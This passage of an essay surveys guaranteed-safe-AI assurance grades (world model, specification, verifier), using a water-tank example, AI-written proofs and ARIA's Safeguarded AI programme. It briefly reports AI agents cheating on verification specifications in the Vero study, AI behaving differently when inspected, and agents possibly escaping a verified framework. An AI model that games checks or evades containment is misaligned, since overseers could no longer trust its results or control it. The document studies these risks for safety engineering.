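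*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions that people often combine under "verified": whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program is tied to a specification, and whether that specification matches what people intended. A V9 grade covers only the first.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. PocketFlow's proof covers four types of action. If one of them were "run any command", the rules on files and tools would offer very little protection. If the pump's AI could send messages to the residents, the wrapper would not stop it from telling them that stagnant water is safe to drink. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods, and also recommend ordinary sandboxing in case the agent finds a way around the framework.

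### Narrow physical systems

The installer can combine the pump wrapper with the audited model of the tank. If the gauge works, the earlier proof then shows that the level stays below 100 litres, whichever AI gives the orders. We grade this claim W3, S3, V9, because it now depends on the tank model.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, for example that a robot must not collide with things or that a drone must stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-made models at W4 or W5, though their definitions suggest W3. The proofs are within reach when a few variables describe everything that matters, as in the verification competition's control tasks with two to six variables.

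The paper's examples become progressively harder. An AI that manages a data centre must allocate computing power and keep unauthorised programs from running. It works mostly with machines that people designed, so engineers could plausibly write an audited model. A household robot must avoid harming people in homes with different layouts, which requires a model of what residents might do. The most distant example is a "climate agent" that would design geoengineering projects and verify that they stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Experts could audit a climate model and call it W3, but "the health of the ecosystem" would need a specification at S6, and nobody could test the projects at full scale without affecting the real climate.

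### Learned causal models with asymptotic checks

When a system is too complicated to model by hand, engineers can learn a distribution over causal models from data. Dalrymple and colleagues grade this approach W2, or W4 if the models pass additional checks. We add a safety specification graded S4, which sets a formal limit on the probability of harm but uses a learned definition of "harm". We grade the verifier V6 because the usual methods become exact only with unlimited computation.

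One such method, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a large population of candidate theories. It gives more weight to those that predicted the latest data well and replaces the poor ones with copies or variations of the good ones. As the population grows, its weighted average approaches the correct average.

The tank shows what a finite population leaves uncertain. Suppose the verifier draws N theories independently from the learned distribution, simulates 1,000 steps with each and counts the floods. If the flood risk under that distribution is p, the typical error in the estimate is

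√(p(1 − p)/N).

For a risk of 0.001, the typical error is as large as the risk with 1,000 draws and a tenth of the risk with 100,000. In practice the draws come from an approximate method and aren't independent, so the installer may not know how fast the error shrinks. More draws also can't correct a distribution that assigns zero probability to rain.

The evidence so far comes from small experiments. In the guardrail test by Bengio and colleagues, the list of candidate theories was guaranteed to include the true one, so the result doesn't show that anyone can list the plausible theories of how a hospital or a city works.

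### General assistants

We grade the evidence that a general assistant will do no serious harm as W0, S1 or S2, and V1 to V4. The assumptions about the world are mostly implicit in the training data (W0). Human raters judge answers (S1), or an AI applies written principles to them (S2). Developers then look for failures through ad hoc red-teaming (V1), standard tests (V2), randomised tests (V3) and automated attacks (V4).

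One case is Anthropic's admittedly subjective judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Experts have to judge whether a model could do a researcher's job, so we grade the specification S1. Standard tests can provide evidence at V2, but the overall claim is only V1 because drawing a conclusion from the scores is subjective. This kind of judgement doesn't need a mathematical model of a research laboratory, so the world model is W0.

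These grades apply to individual claims about an assistant rather than to the assistant itself. If Claude Opus 4.6 ran inside a verified framework and could act only through it, the claim "it reads no file outside this folder" could have the profile W5, S3, V9, while the claim "it gives no harmful advice" would still depend on judges and tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare relying on testing with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory, but bridge engineers had an easier problem because collapse is a well-defined event and steel doesn't behave differently when inspected, as an AI system may.

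### Code translation and nucleic-acid screening

Two of the paper's examples show why some guarantees are much nearer than others. In one, an AI translates a program between languages, such as from C to Rust. The translation has to behave like the original and be free of specified types of security hole. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Experts can write and audit both, so we grade the goal W3, S3, V9.

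Suppose the old pump program stores the water level as a whole number from 0 to 255. If it adds 10 to 250, the result wraps round to 4. A Rust version that stops with an error instead would behave differently. But if the audited limits cap the gauge reading and every sum at 110, this case never arises and the proof can ignore it.

The original program can serve as most of the specification, because it already gives a precise answer for every permitted input. A single input on which the two programs disagree shows a mistake, and a computer can run both in milliseconds. But if the old program has a security hole, no translation can both copy its behaviour on every input and remove the hole, so someone has to specify which behaviour to keep. A perfect translation also keeps the old program's errors, so if the C version lets the tank fill to 104 litres, the Rust version will too.

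Dalrymple and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had solved some simple cases of translating older software, in which the program only calculates a result and changes nothing else. The general case is harder. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build verified software, and lists certified translation from C to Rust among the next steps.

The screening example concerns machines that make DNA and other nucleic acids to order. An AI would have to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other threats to health, and accept those with beneficial uses. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. A real guarantee would need roughly W3, S6 and V9. A screen using a network trained on known sequences would be nearer to W1, S4 and V3.

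The screen has no original program that gives the right answer. Whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on how it behaves in living cells, and researchers can't settle that by running two pieces of code. Rejecting every unfamiliar sequence wouldn't solve the problem, because it would meet the safety half of the specification but block the medical research that the other half is meant to allow.

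A narrower version, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, is much closer. Engineers could list forbidden sequences and prove that the machine's software never accepts one. This would combine an S3 rule with a V9 proof, but the proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

### Proofs and programs written by AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour. They suggested training an AI to do this work by having it read mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover. They thought such an AI would be safe partly because it would learn little about the outside world.

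By 2026, researchers were giving the work to general coding agents instead. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) cites success rates of about 12 to 48 per cent for earlier AI provers for Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. It reports better results from giving whole theorems to Claude Code. General agents have a lot of knowledge about the outside world, so the 2024 safety argument no longer applies. Users have to rely on the proof checker to reject anything false.

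Three other studies measured success on software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the specifications for 43 software projects in Lean and 90 minutes for each project. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to resolve 500 real issues in Python projects and prove that its solutions were correct. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested whether three language models could produce C functions that VeriFast, an automatic verifier, would accept.

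| Study | Task | Specifications | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Write the code and all proofs | Given | Best agent completed 27 of 43 projects |
| Ye and colleagues | Write all proofs for existing code | Given | Best agent completed 25 of 43 |
| Ma and colleagues | Resolve an issue and prove the solution correct | Given | 94 to 95% |
| Ma and colleagues | The same | Written by the AI | 84 to 85% |
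| *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* | Produce verified C functions | Written by the AI from more or less complete descriptions | 31% of 2,727 attempts |

The best agent in the *Vero* tests, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, satisfied 87 per cent of the individual specifications. It completed 27 of the 43 projects, which have about 63 specifications each on average. If failures were independent, it would complete a project of that size only once in about 5,000 attempts, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unsatisfied specifications often depended on the same few missing invariants. In the tank example, an engineer might similarly prove forty small facts about the pump but never find the statement about the delayed gauge that the overflow proof needs.

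The graders rejected 14 per cent of GPT-5.5's remaining specifications as attempts to cheat, which suggests that users should keep the checker and the specifications out of the agent's reach. In a few other cases the agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify. The new code was correct but less efficient, and the specifications didn't cover efficiency.

Ma and colleagues' results depended on the quality of the specification. Without any help, Claude Opus 4.8 produced solutions that passed the hidden tests for 85 per cent of the issues. Asking it to write and prove its own specification made almost no difference, while giving it a correct one raised the figure to about 95 per cent. Only 46 to 61 per cent of the specifications it wrote itself passed separate checks, depending on the verification tool. Most of those that failed covered only part of what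 the issue required.

The same study shows the gap between standard tests (V2) and an active search for failures (V4 or V5). When AI auditors looked for inputs on which an accepted solution differed from the human one, the share of issues with an acceptable solution fell from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent. That is a loss of nearly a third of the issues that had passed. Ma and colleagues put it at about a quarter, which is the drop as a share of all 500 issues.

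The repaired Python programs don't reach V9, even with the proofs. The agent proves a version of its solution in a language the verifier can handle and submits a separate Python version, and a panel of three AI auditors judges whether the two match. The proof also relies on summaries of existing code, which the researchers checked by fuzzing and further audits. We would grade the proved version V9, but the claim about the Python program that people run no higher than the weakest step it depends on.

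Some projects have tried to verify whole systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes agents that work on xv6, a small operating system. The agents change the specifications of individual functions as well as the proofs. If those specifications don't fit together, the checker rejects the theorem about the whole system, so people can focus their audit on that theorem.

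In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing a group of AI agents for five weeks and producing a chain of verified parts, from an application down to a processor design that he sent for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs. This is one researcher's account of his own project. The proofs cover the design but not the finished chip, so the hardware attacks described earlier remain possible.

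*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* is directly relevant to the V9 grade, which allows a result from a program that may have bugs. Its agents built verified checkers for the certificates that several kinds of automatic solver produce. One of these checkers was as fast as the fastest unverified checker of its type.

Together, these results greatly reduce the work needed to reach V9 for software when somebody supplies a good specification, but they don't make it easier to describe a river or define harm to a patient.

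### Near-term candidates and the portfolio

Dalrymple and colleagues list several devices that wouldn't need complicated models or specifications: AI hardware that works only in a permitted place (geofencing), hardware that stops working after a set time, hardware that an operator can slow down or switch off remotely, and sensors that erase their secret keys when somebody tampers with them.

For most of these we expect W3, S3 and V9. An engineer could prove that a chip stops whenever its location reading is outside the permitted area, but she would need an audited physical model to show that nobody can fake the reading. Remote shut-off has a similar weakness, because an attacker might block the signal. Combining it with a time limit helps, because a chip that needs fresh permission every hour to keep running will stop if the signal is blocked.

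These devices are also part of Dalrymple and colleagues' argument for funding cheap methods such as red-teaming and ambitious ones such as proofs at the same time. Nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerously capable, so society needs the best protection available at each moment. The tests and simple devices will still be useful if the ambitious work fails or arrives late, and the methods can back each other up if it succeeds.

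They also argue that once somebody has written good specifications and verification tools, checking the next AI system should cost much less. Developers otherwise have to repeat thorough tests for every new system, which tempts them to cut corners. The containment proof, for example, stays valid when the developer installs a new model. The argument is weaker for general assistants, because each new ability may create harms that the old specification doesn't mention.

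The portfolio argument is sound, but it doesn't determine how to divide the money. A funder with a fixed budget still has to guess which methods will be ready in time.

### How ARIA changed its plans

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has had to make that guess more than once. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed, began in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

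The plan had three technical areas. The first would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. The third would apply the result to problems such as running energy networks and planning clinical trials.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second area shortly before applications for its main grant closed. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports Dalrymple's reasons. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that ordinary AI development would soon provide many of the skills the programme had planned to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant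 would win the grant. He suggested a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a test of the new direction.

ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems and moved that area towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. This assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA said had proved false. It judged the need for reliable tools most urgent in cybersecurity. Existing projects on physical systems would continue to their planned end. The team on one of these had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

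Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. The second programme thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that the £18 million has gone to the tools, which should now let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. She also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity and may extend to physical systems and scientific models as the tools improve.

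ARIA's current call, described on a newer version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, is for teams to build security-critical software for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and clearly stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system.

These decisions are limited evidence about feasibility. ARIA's stated reasons for cancelling the work on physical systems were the speed of AI progress, the urgency of cyberattacks and the politics of AI deployment, not a failed attempt to verify a system such as a power grid. The cancellation of the machine-learning area shows that Dalrymple expected AI to become good at writing proofs, and the results from 2026 partly support that expectation. But the AI progress he cited was in software tasks, and it is weak evidence that anyone will soon have an accurate model of how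 people use electricity or respond to a drug.

There is better evidence for verified software. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs took so much labour that the method didn't scale well, but AI could change that. She is more cautious about other fields, writing that it is hard to forecast how far the methods will extend and that for some scientific models the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency. For example, a model of an epidemic can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the epidemic.

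The attacks on the newly verified software should provide evidence that can't be obtained from proofs. If an attacker breaks a component whose proof is correct, the mistake must be in the assumptions, in the specification or in the link between the proof and the running program. Engineers could use a record of such failures to estimate the model and specification terms that the tank's installer had to invent.

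## Comparing proposals and partial systems by their grades

Several research groups have different plans for building guaranteed safe AI. A funder might use the grades to rank these plans, and a customer might use them to rank finished systems. Both need to know whether a grade describes what a project hopes to achieve or what it has already achieved.

### How the paper places research agendas

Dalrymple and colleagues chart each scale and place named approaches along it in three colours. Green approaches belong to the guaranteed safe family. Yellow ones come close, or may belong depending on details their proposers haven't settled. The researchers think red ones provide no high-assurance quantitative guarantee.

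The verifier chart has 17 entries. Eight are techniques or practices, such as manual red-teaming, automated evaluations and optimal control. The other nine are research agendas, seven of which the paper's introduction also lists as central examples of the guaranteed safe family:

- Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI
- Bengio's cautious scientist AI
- Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems
- Stuart Russell's provably beneficial AI
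- Verified AI, from Sanjit Seshia's group
- Jeannette Wing's trustworthy AI
- Christian Szegedy's autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary mathematics into formal language

The remaining two are Shane Legg's System Two Safety and Yann LeCun's design for autonomous machine intelligence.

Techniques and agendas are hard to rank on one scale. Manual red-teaming is a technique, and a company can finish a round of it this month. But Verified AI is an agenda of 15 principles that teams could follow with quite different verifiers, so its single place on the chart represents a range of possible systems.

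An approach's colour also can't be worked out from its position, because the position concerns only one component and the colour shows whether the approach as a whole gives a guarantee. A team that planned flawless proofs but had no safety specification would rank high on the verifier chart but couldn't guarantee anything about safety. A yellow approach might turn green without new experiments if its proposers wrote down the missing details.

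### Three agendas across the scales

Safeguarded AI and cautious scientist AI appear on all three charts. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a language model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, appears only on the specification chart.

In the text of their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world models in Bengio's approach and in Tegmark and Omohundro's, giving the latter W4. They don't grade any named agenda when they discuss specifications and verifiers, so we assigned the other grades in this table based on the definitions of the levels.

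| Agenda | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious scientist AI | W2, or W4 with more checks (the paper's grade) | S4 | V6 |
| Safeguarded AI | W3 | S5 | V9 |
| Constitutional AI | None proposed | S2 | None proposed |

We reuse the learned guardrail's earlier S4 and V6 grades for cautious scientist AI. We grade Safeguarded AI on its original plan, in which people would audit models and specifications written with AI help and the gatekeeper would verify each output.

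Constitutional AI fits S2 closely, because its principles are in ordinary language and a neural network interprets them. It has no full profile of its own because it supplies only the specification. A developer who uses it has to get a world model and a verifier elsewhere, and we graded those W0 and V1 to V4 for today's general assistants. Comparing it with Safeguarded AI on the specification chart therefore means comparing one part of a system with a plan for a whole system.

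The charts also date from 2024. ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI and redirected the programme towards verified security software. A proof that a login program rejects every wrong password would probably be graded W3, S3, V9. This is a narrower goal than the original plan, but much closer to a product that customers can install.

### When one profile outranks another

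One profile outranks another if it is at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. A proof that the tank can't overflow in the audited model (W3, S3, V9) outranks 3,000 random tests in the same model (W3, S3, V3).

Many pairs of systems can't be ranked overall. The verified wrapper around an AI agent has the profile W5, S3, V9, and the guardrail that uses learned causal models has W2, S4, V6. The wrapper is higher on the world-model and verifier scales, but the guardrail is higher on the safety-specification scale, so neither outranks the other.

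We can count how often this happens. A scale with n levels has n(n + 1)/2 pairs in which one level is at or below another, counting each level paired with itself. That gives 21 pairs for W, 36 for S and 66 for V, and

21 × 36 × 66 = 49,896.

Excluding the 528 cases in which a profile is paired with itself, one profile outranks the other in 49,368 of the 139,128 pairs, or only about 35 per cent. The profile W3, S3, V9 outranks 159 others, is outranked by 29, and is neither above nor below the remaining 339.

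Real systems won't be spread evenly over the 528 profiles, but unranked pairs should still be common. Broad claims are harder to model and prove, so a team that raises its S grade will often have to accept a lower W or V grade.

A ranking is useful only for comparing two ways of supporting the same claim. Even a clear ranking can mislead if the claims differ, as with the W5 claim about pump orders and the W3 claim about floods.

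### Why the numbers can't be added

A customer who wants a single score may be tempted to add the levels, which would give the wrapper 5 + 3 + 9 = 17 and the guardrail 2 + 4 + 6 = 12.

These totals depend on how finely the scales are divided. Suppose another system has the profile W3, S5, V3, which adds up to 11, one point below the guardrail. If the paper had treated black-box and white-box fuzzing as one level, the guardrail's V6 would have been V5 and the two systems would have tied, though neither would be any safer or more dangerous.

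Adding grades also treats every step as equally valuable. A developer would gain one point for replacing ad hoc trials with standard tests (V1 to V2) and the same for replacing partial coverage with a sound bound (V8 to V9), but a level does not correspond to a fixed reduction in risk. The verifier would also supply up to 10 of the 22 possible points and the world model only 5, just because the verifier scale has more levels. Averaging grades has the same faults.

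Two systems with the same profile can still differ greatly. We have given W3, S3, V9 to a tank controller, a translated computer program and a chip that works only in a permitted place. Two tank controllers with this profile could also have very different upper bounds on flood risk, such as 0.1 per cent and 20 per cent.

Risk bounds over different periods are comparable only once they are converted to the same period. Suppose one installer proves that the flood risk is at most 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps, and another proves that it is at most 0.05 per cent over 100 steps. The second installer needs ten consecutive guarantees to cover 1,000 steps, and their bounds add up to 0.5 per cent, five times the first installer's figure.

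### Plans and results

Ranking approaches by what they would deliver if they succeeded is useful for surveying research, but it is a poor way to grade a system that somebody wants to use now.

A team can raise its planned grade just by making its plan more ambitious. For example, a proposal to derive the tank's behaviour from physics is graded W4, above a plumber's finished and audited model at W3.

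A small experiment may deserve a higher grade than the plan it is meant to support, so its grade can mislead. The guardrail experiment by Bengio and colleagues used a complete list of theories, which an expert could audit (W3), and a formal rule for harm (S3). But the plan has a W2 world model and an S4 specification, because it is meant for settings where nobody can list the theories or write down a simple rule for harm.

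Unfinished components are hard to grade. A readable causal model that an engineer has written but nobody has audited has no clear grade, because it isn't a black box (W1) or a learned generator of models (W2), and W3 requires a full audit. The specification scale has a similar gap when an AI has written formal rules and people have checked only half of them. Incomplete work is easier to grade on the verifier scale, because an exhaustive check that stops early may still give a V8 result.

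We think it is safest to grade only claims that depend entirely on finished parts. If the plumber has audited the equations for the pump but not those for the roof, a claim about how much the pump delivers can be W3. The overflow claim can't be W3 yet, because it depends on both sets of equations. An invented grade such as W2.5 would hide which equations hadn't been audited.

### Other scales measure other things

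Several other schemes grade assurance, and it is tempting to look for a conversion table. None would work, because the schemes grade different objects.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes them as grading the assurance of the evaluation process. On that description, a product can earn a high level through thorough evaluation even if its security claims are very limited. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, instead grades software by the consequences of its failure, which makes it closer to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels than to the V scale.

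*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers outside audits of AI companies, proposes a scale for yet another object. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how confident auditors are in their conclusions about a company's safety and security practices. A high level does not mean the company's practices are good, since auditors could be highly confident that the safeguards are very poor.

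| Level | Typical length | What the auditors still have to assume | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | That most of what the company tells them is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | That the areas they sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
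| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. They did not yet consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible.

These levels address a gap in the W, S and V grades. A proof about the pump controller is useless if the installer fits a different controller. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the company has deployed the model they examined, while at AAL-1 they would largely accept the company's word. A system could therefore have a V9 proof with only a signed statement linking that proof to the running product.

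*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) grades methods of verification, as the 2024 paper's V scale does, and labels its levels V1 to V5. V5 means theorem proving in this paper but white-box fuzzing in the 2024 paper, so a quoted V grade is ambiguous unless its source is named.

Their V1 is simulation, V2 a probabilistic bound from model checking, V3 a monitor that enforces rules while the agent runs, V4 a proof for runs of limited length, and V5 a proof for runs of any length. If the methods are sound, their V2, V4 and V5 would all count as V9 on the 2024 scale. Their V3 has no counterpart there, because a monitor may stop a flood but doesn't by itself give the customer a figure before the pump is switched on.

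The pilot study tested only part of their V1, namely ways of getting a language model to write test scenarios. The researchers generated 1,800 scenarios for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam. A language model then judged which of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered.

Prompts that included a structured description of an industry's rules averaged 48 per cent coverage, compared with 45 per cent for prompts with retrieved text, 41 per cent for plain prompts and 33 per cent for prompts built around invented users. The structured description's lead over retrieved text and plain prompts was not statistically significant.

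Luong Tuan and Sanyal also propose a "Trust Certificate" for agents that pass at least 95 per cent of their tests, provided that the tests cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable rules. They state that no agent in the pilot reached that coverage. The coverage condition matters because they found that a typical test suite in the pilot covered 48 per cent of the rules, so an agent could pass every test while more than half of the rules went untested.

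### Who wrote the specification, and do graders agree?

Yin's own scale, the Verification Autonomy Levels, is based on who decided what to verify. At L0, the only check is a language model's statement that its answer is correct. L1 uses fixed rules derived from the text of the problem. L2 compares the answer with an independent source of truth, such as a measurement. L3 encodes one property in a system that can settle it completely, and L4 does so for a whole domain. L5 would settle every property in every domain, which Yin argues is impossible.

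Moving from L2 to L3 means going from checking proposed answers to showing that there are no others. In one of Yin's tests, a problem had two solutions, 0 and 2, but the AI proposed only 2. That answer passed the check, which substituted it into the problem. Solving for the complete set of solutions revealed the missing 0. Similarly, a tester who lists three ways to flood the tank and confirms that each one works has shown that her list is correct, but not that it is complete.

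This scale does not line up with the S and V grades. Yin describes a system where a formal proof checker accepts each step of an argument, but a language model wrote the statements being proved. The claim "this statement is proved" gets L4, while "this answer is correct" gets L0. On the 2024 scales, the result would be a V9 proof of an unaudited specification. Yin also warns that levels do not measure reliability, since a verifier at L2 can be right more often than one at L3.

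A scale is of little use if two people give the same system different grades, and Yin is unusual in having tested this. The measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two raters agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Under the first version of the rules, agreement was 50 per cent and κ was 0.445, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 10 per cent.

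Four language-model raters who had not seen Yin's answers used clearer rules to grade 48 to 54 verification schemes, and κ between pairs of them was 0.77 to 0.84. Agreement between a language model and Yin was much lower, at 0.445 in the first round and 0.549 and 0.434 in later rounds, all below the 0.7 that Yin treats as strong. The clearer rules made the models agree with one another but did not reliably bring them closer to Yin, who wrote the rules. The improvement from 0.445 to the 0.77–0.84 range may be partly an illusion, because the first figure seems to compare a model with Yin, while the later ones compare models with each other.

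No human raters took part, and Yin says that agreement among language models shows only that they can repeat the procedure. The raters may share a misreading. The W scale could easily perform as badly, because the 2024 paper's definitions and examples are inconsistent about hand-written models.

The evidence for both of these 2026 scales is preliminary. Yin's scale comes from a single-author preprint, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal promise some of their data "at paper acceptance", which suggests that their paper had not yet passed peer review.

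### What a fair comparison has to report

A customer can use a profile only if it comes with other information, most importantly the scope of the claim. Yin argues that developers should declare the scope in advance, as a condition that anyone can check before running the system. "Covered tanks with a pump that delivers at most 4 litres per step" meets this standard, but "buildings where the controller works well" doesn't, because it would make the claim true whatever happened. Yin also suggests testing cases just outside the declared limits, where the guarantee ought to fail. If a tank with a stronger pump never floods in these tests, the developer may have drawn the limits in the wrong place or left out whatever keeps the tank safe.

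The customer also needs the assumptions, the numerical bound with its period and confidence, and the evidence for each grade, including who examined it. An expiry condition is useful too. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when something important changes, such as the model version. If somebody updates the pump controller, a proof about the old version is still mathematically valid, but it no longer supports the claim about the building.

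Here is such a report for two invented pump controllers.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned profile | W3, S3, V9 | W3, S5, V9 |
| Profile shown so far | W3, S3, V9 | W1, S3, V3 |
| Scope | One covered tank, any draws from 0 to 5 litres | One building on ordinary evenings |
| Bound on overflow in 1,000 steps | 0.1%, proved in the model | 0.1%, with 95% confidence, in the simulator |
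| Main assumption | The pump sticks with probability at most 10⁻⁶ per step | The simulator is accurate, and future evenings resemble the recorded ones |
| Evidence for the world model | A plumber audited every equation | The simulator predicted a month of unused records well |
| Evidence for the specification | The overflow rule and a measurement of the rim | The same, plus 39 rules that an AI drafted and nobody has audited |
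| Evidence for the verifier | An independent checker accepted the certificate | 3,000 random runs without a flood |
| Expires when | The pump's next inspection is due | Somebody retrains the simulator or the controller |

B ranks higher than A when they are graded on their plans, because B's specification would be broader. When they are graded on results, A ranks higher on world model and verifier, and their specifications get the same grade. The two bounds are the same number, but only A's covers a holiday when nobody draws any water.

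A customer who has to choose today and cares mainly about floods should buy A, after asking where the figure of 10⁻⁶ came from. If its only source is the pump manufacturer's brochure, the bound is no more reliable than the brochure, even with a V9 grade. It would also be sensible for two people to assign the grades separately and report any disagreement.

A funder might still prefer B because its 39 unaudited rules may cover stagnant water, which A's rule ignores. The report lists the remaining work: an audit of those rules, a model that people can read, and a proof. The funder can then estimate each item's cost and chance of success, which the planned grade of W3, S5, V9 deliberately excludes.
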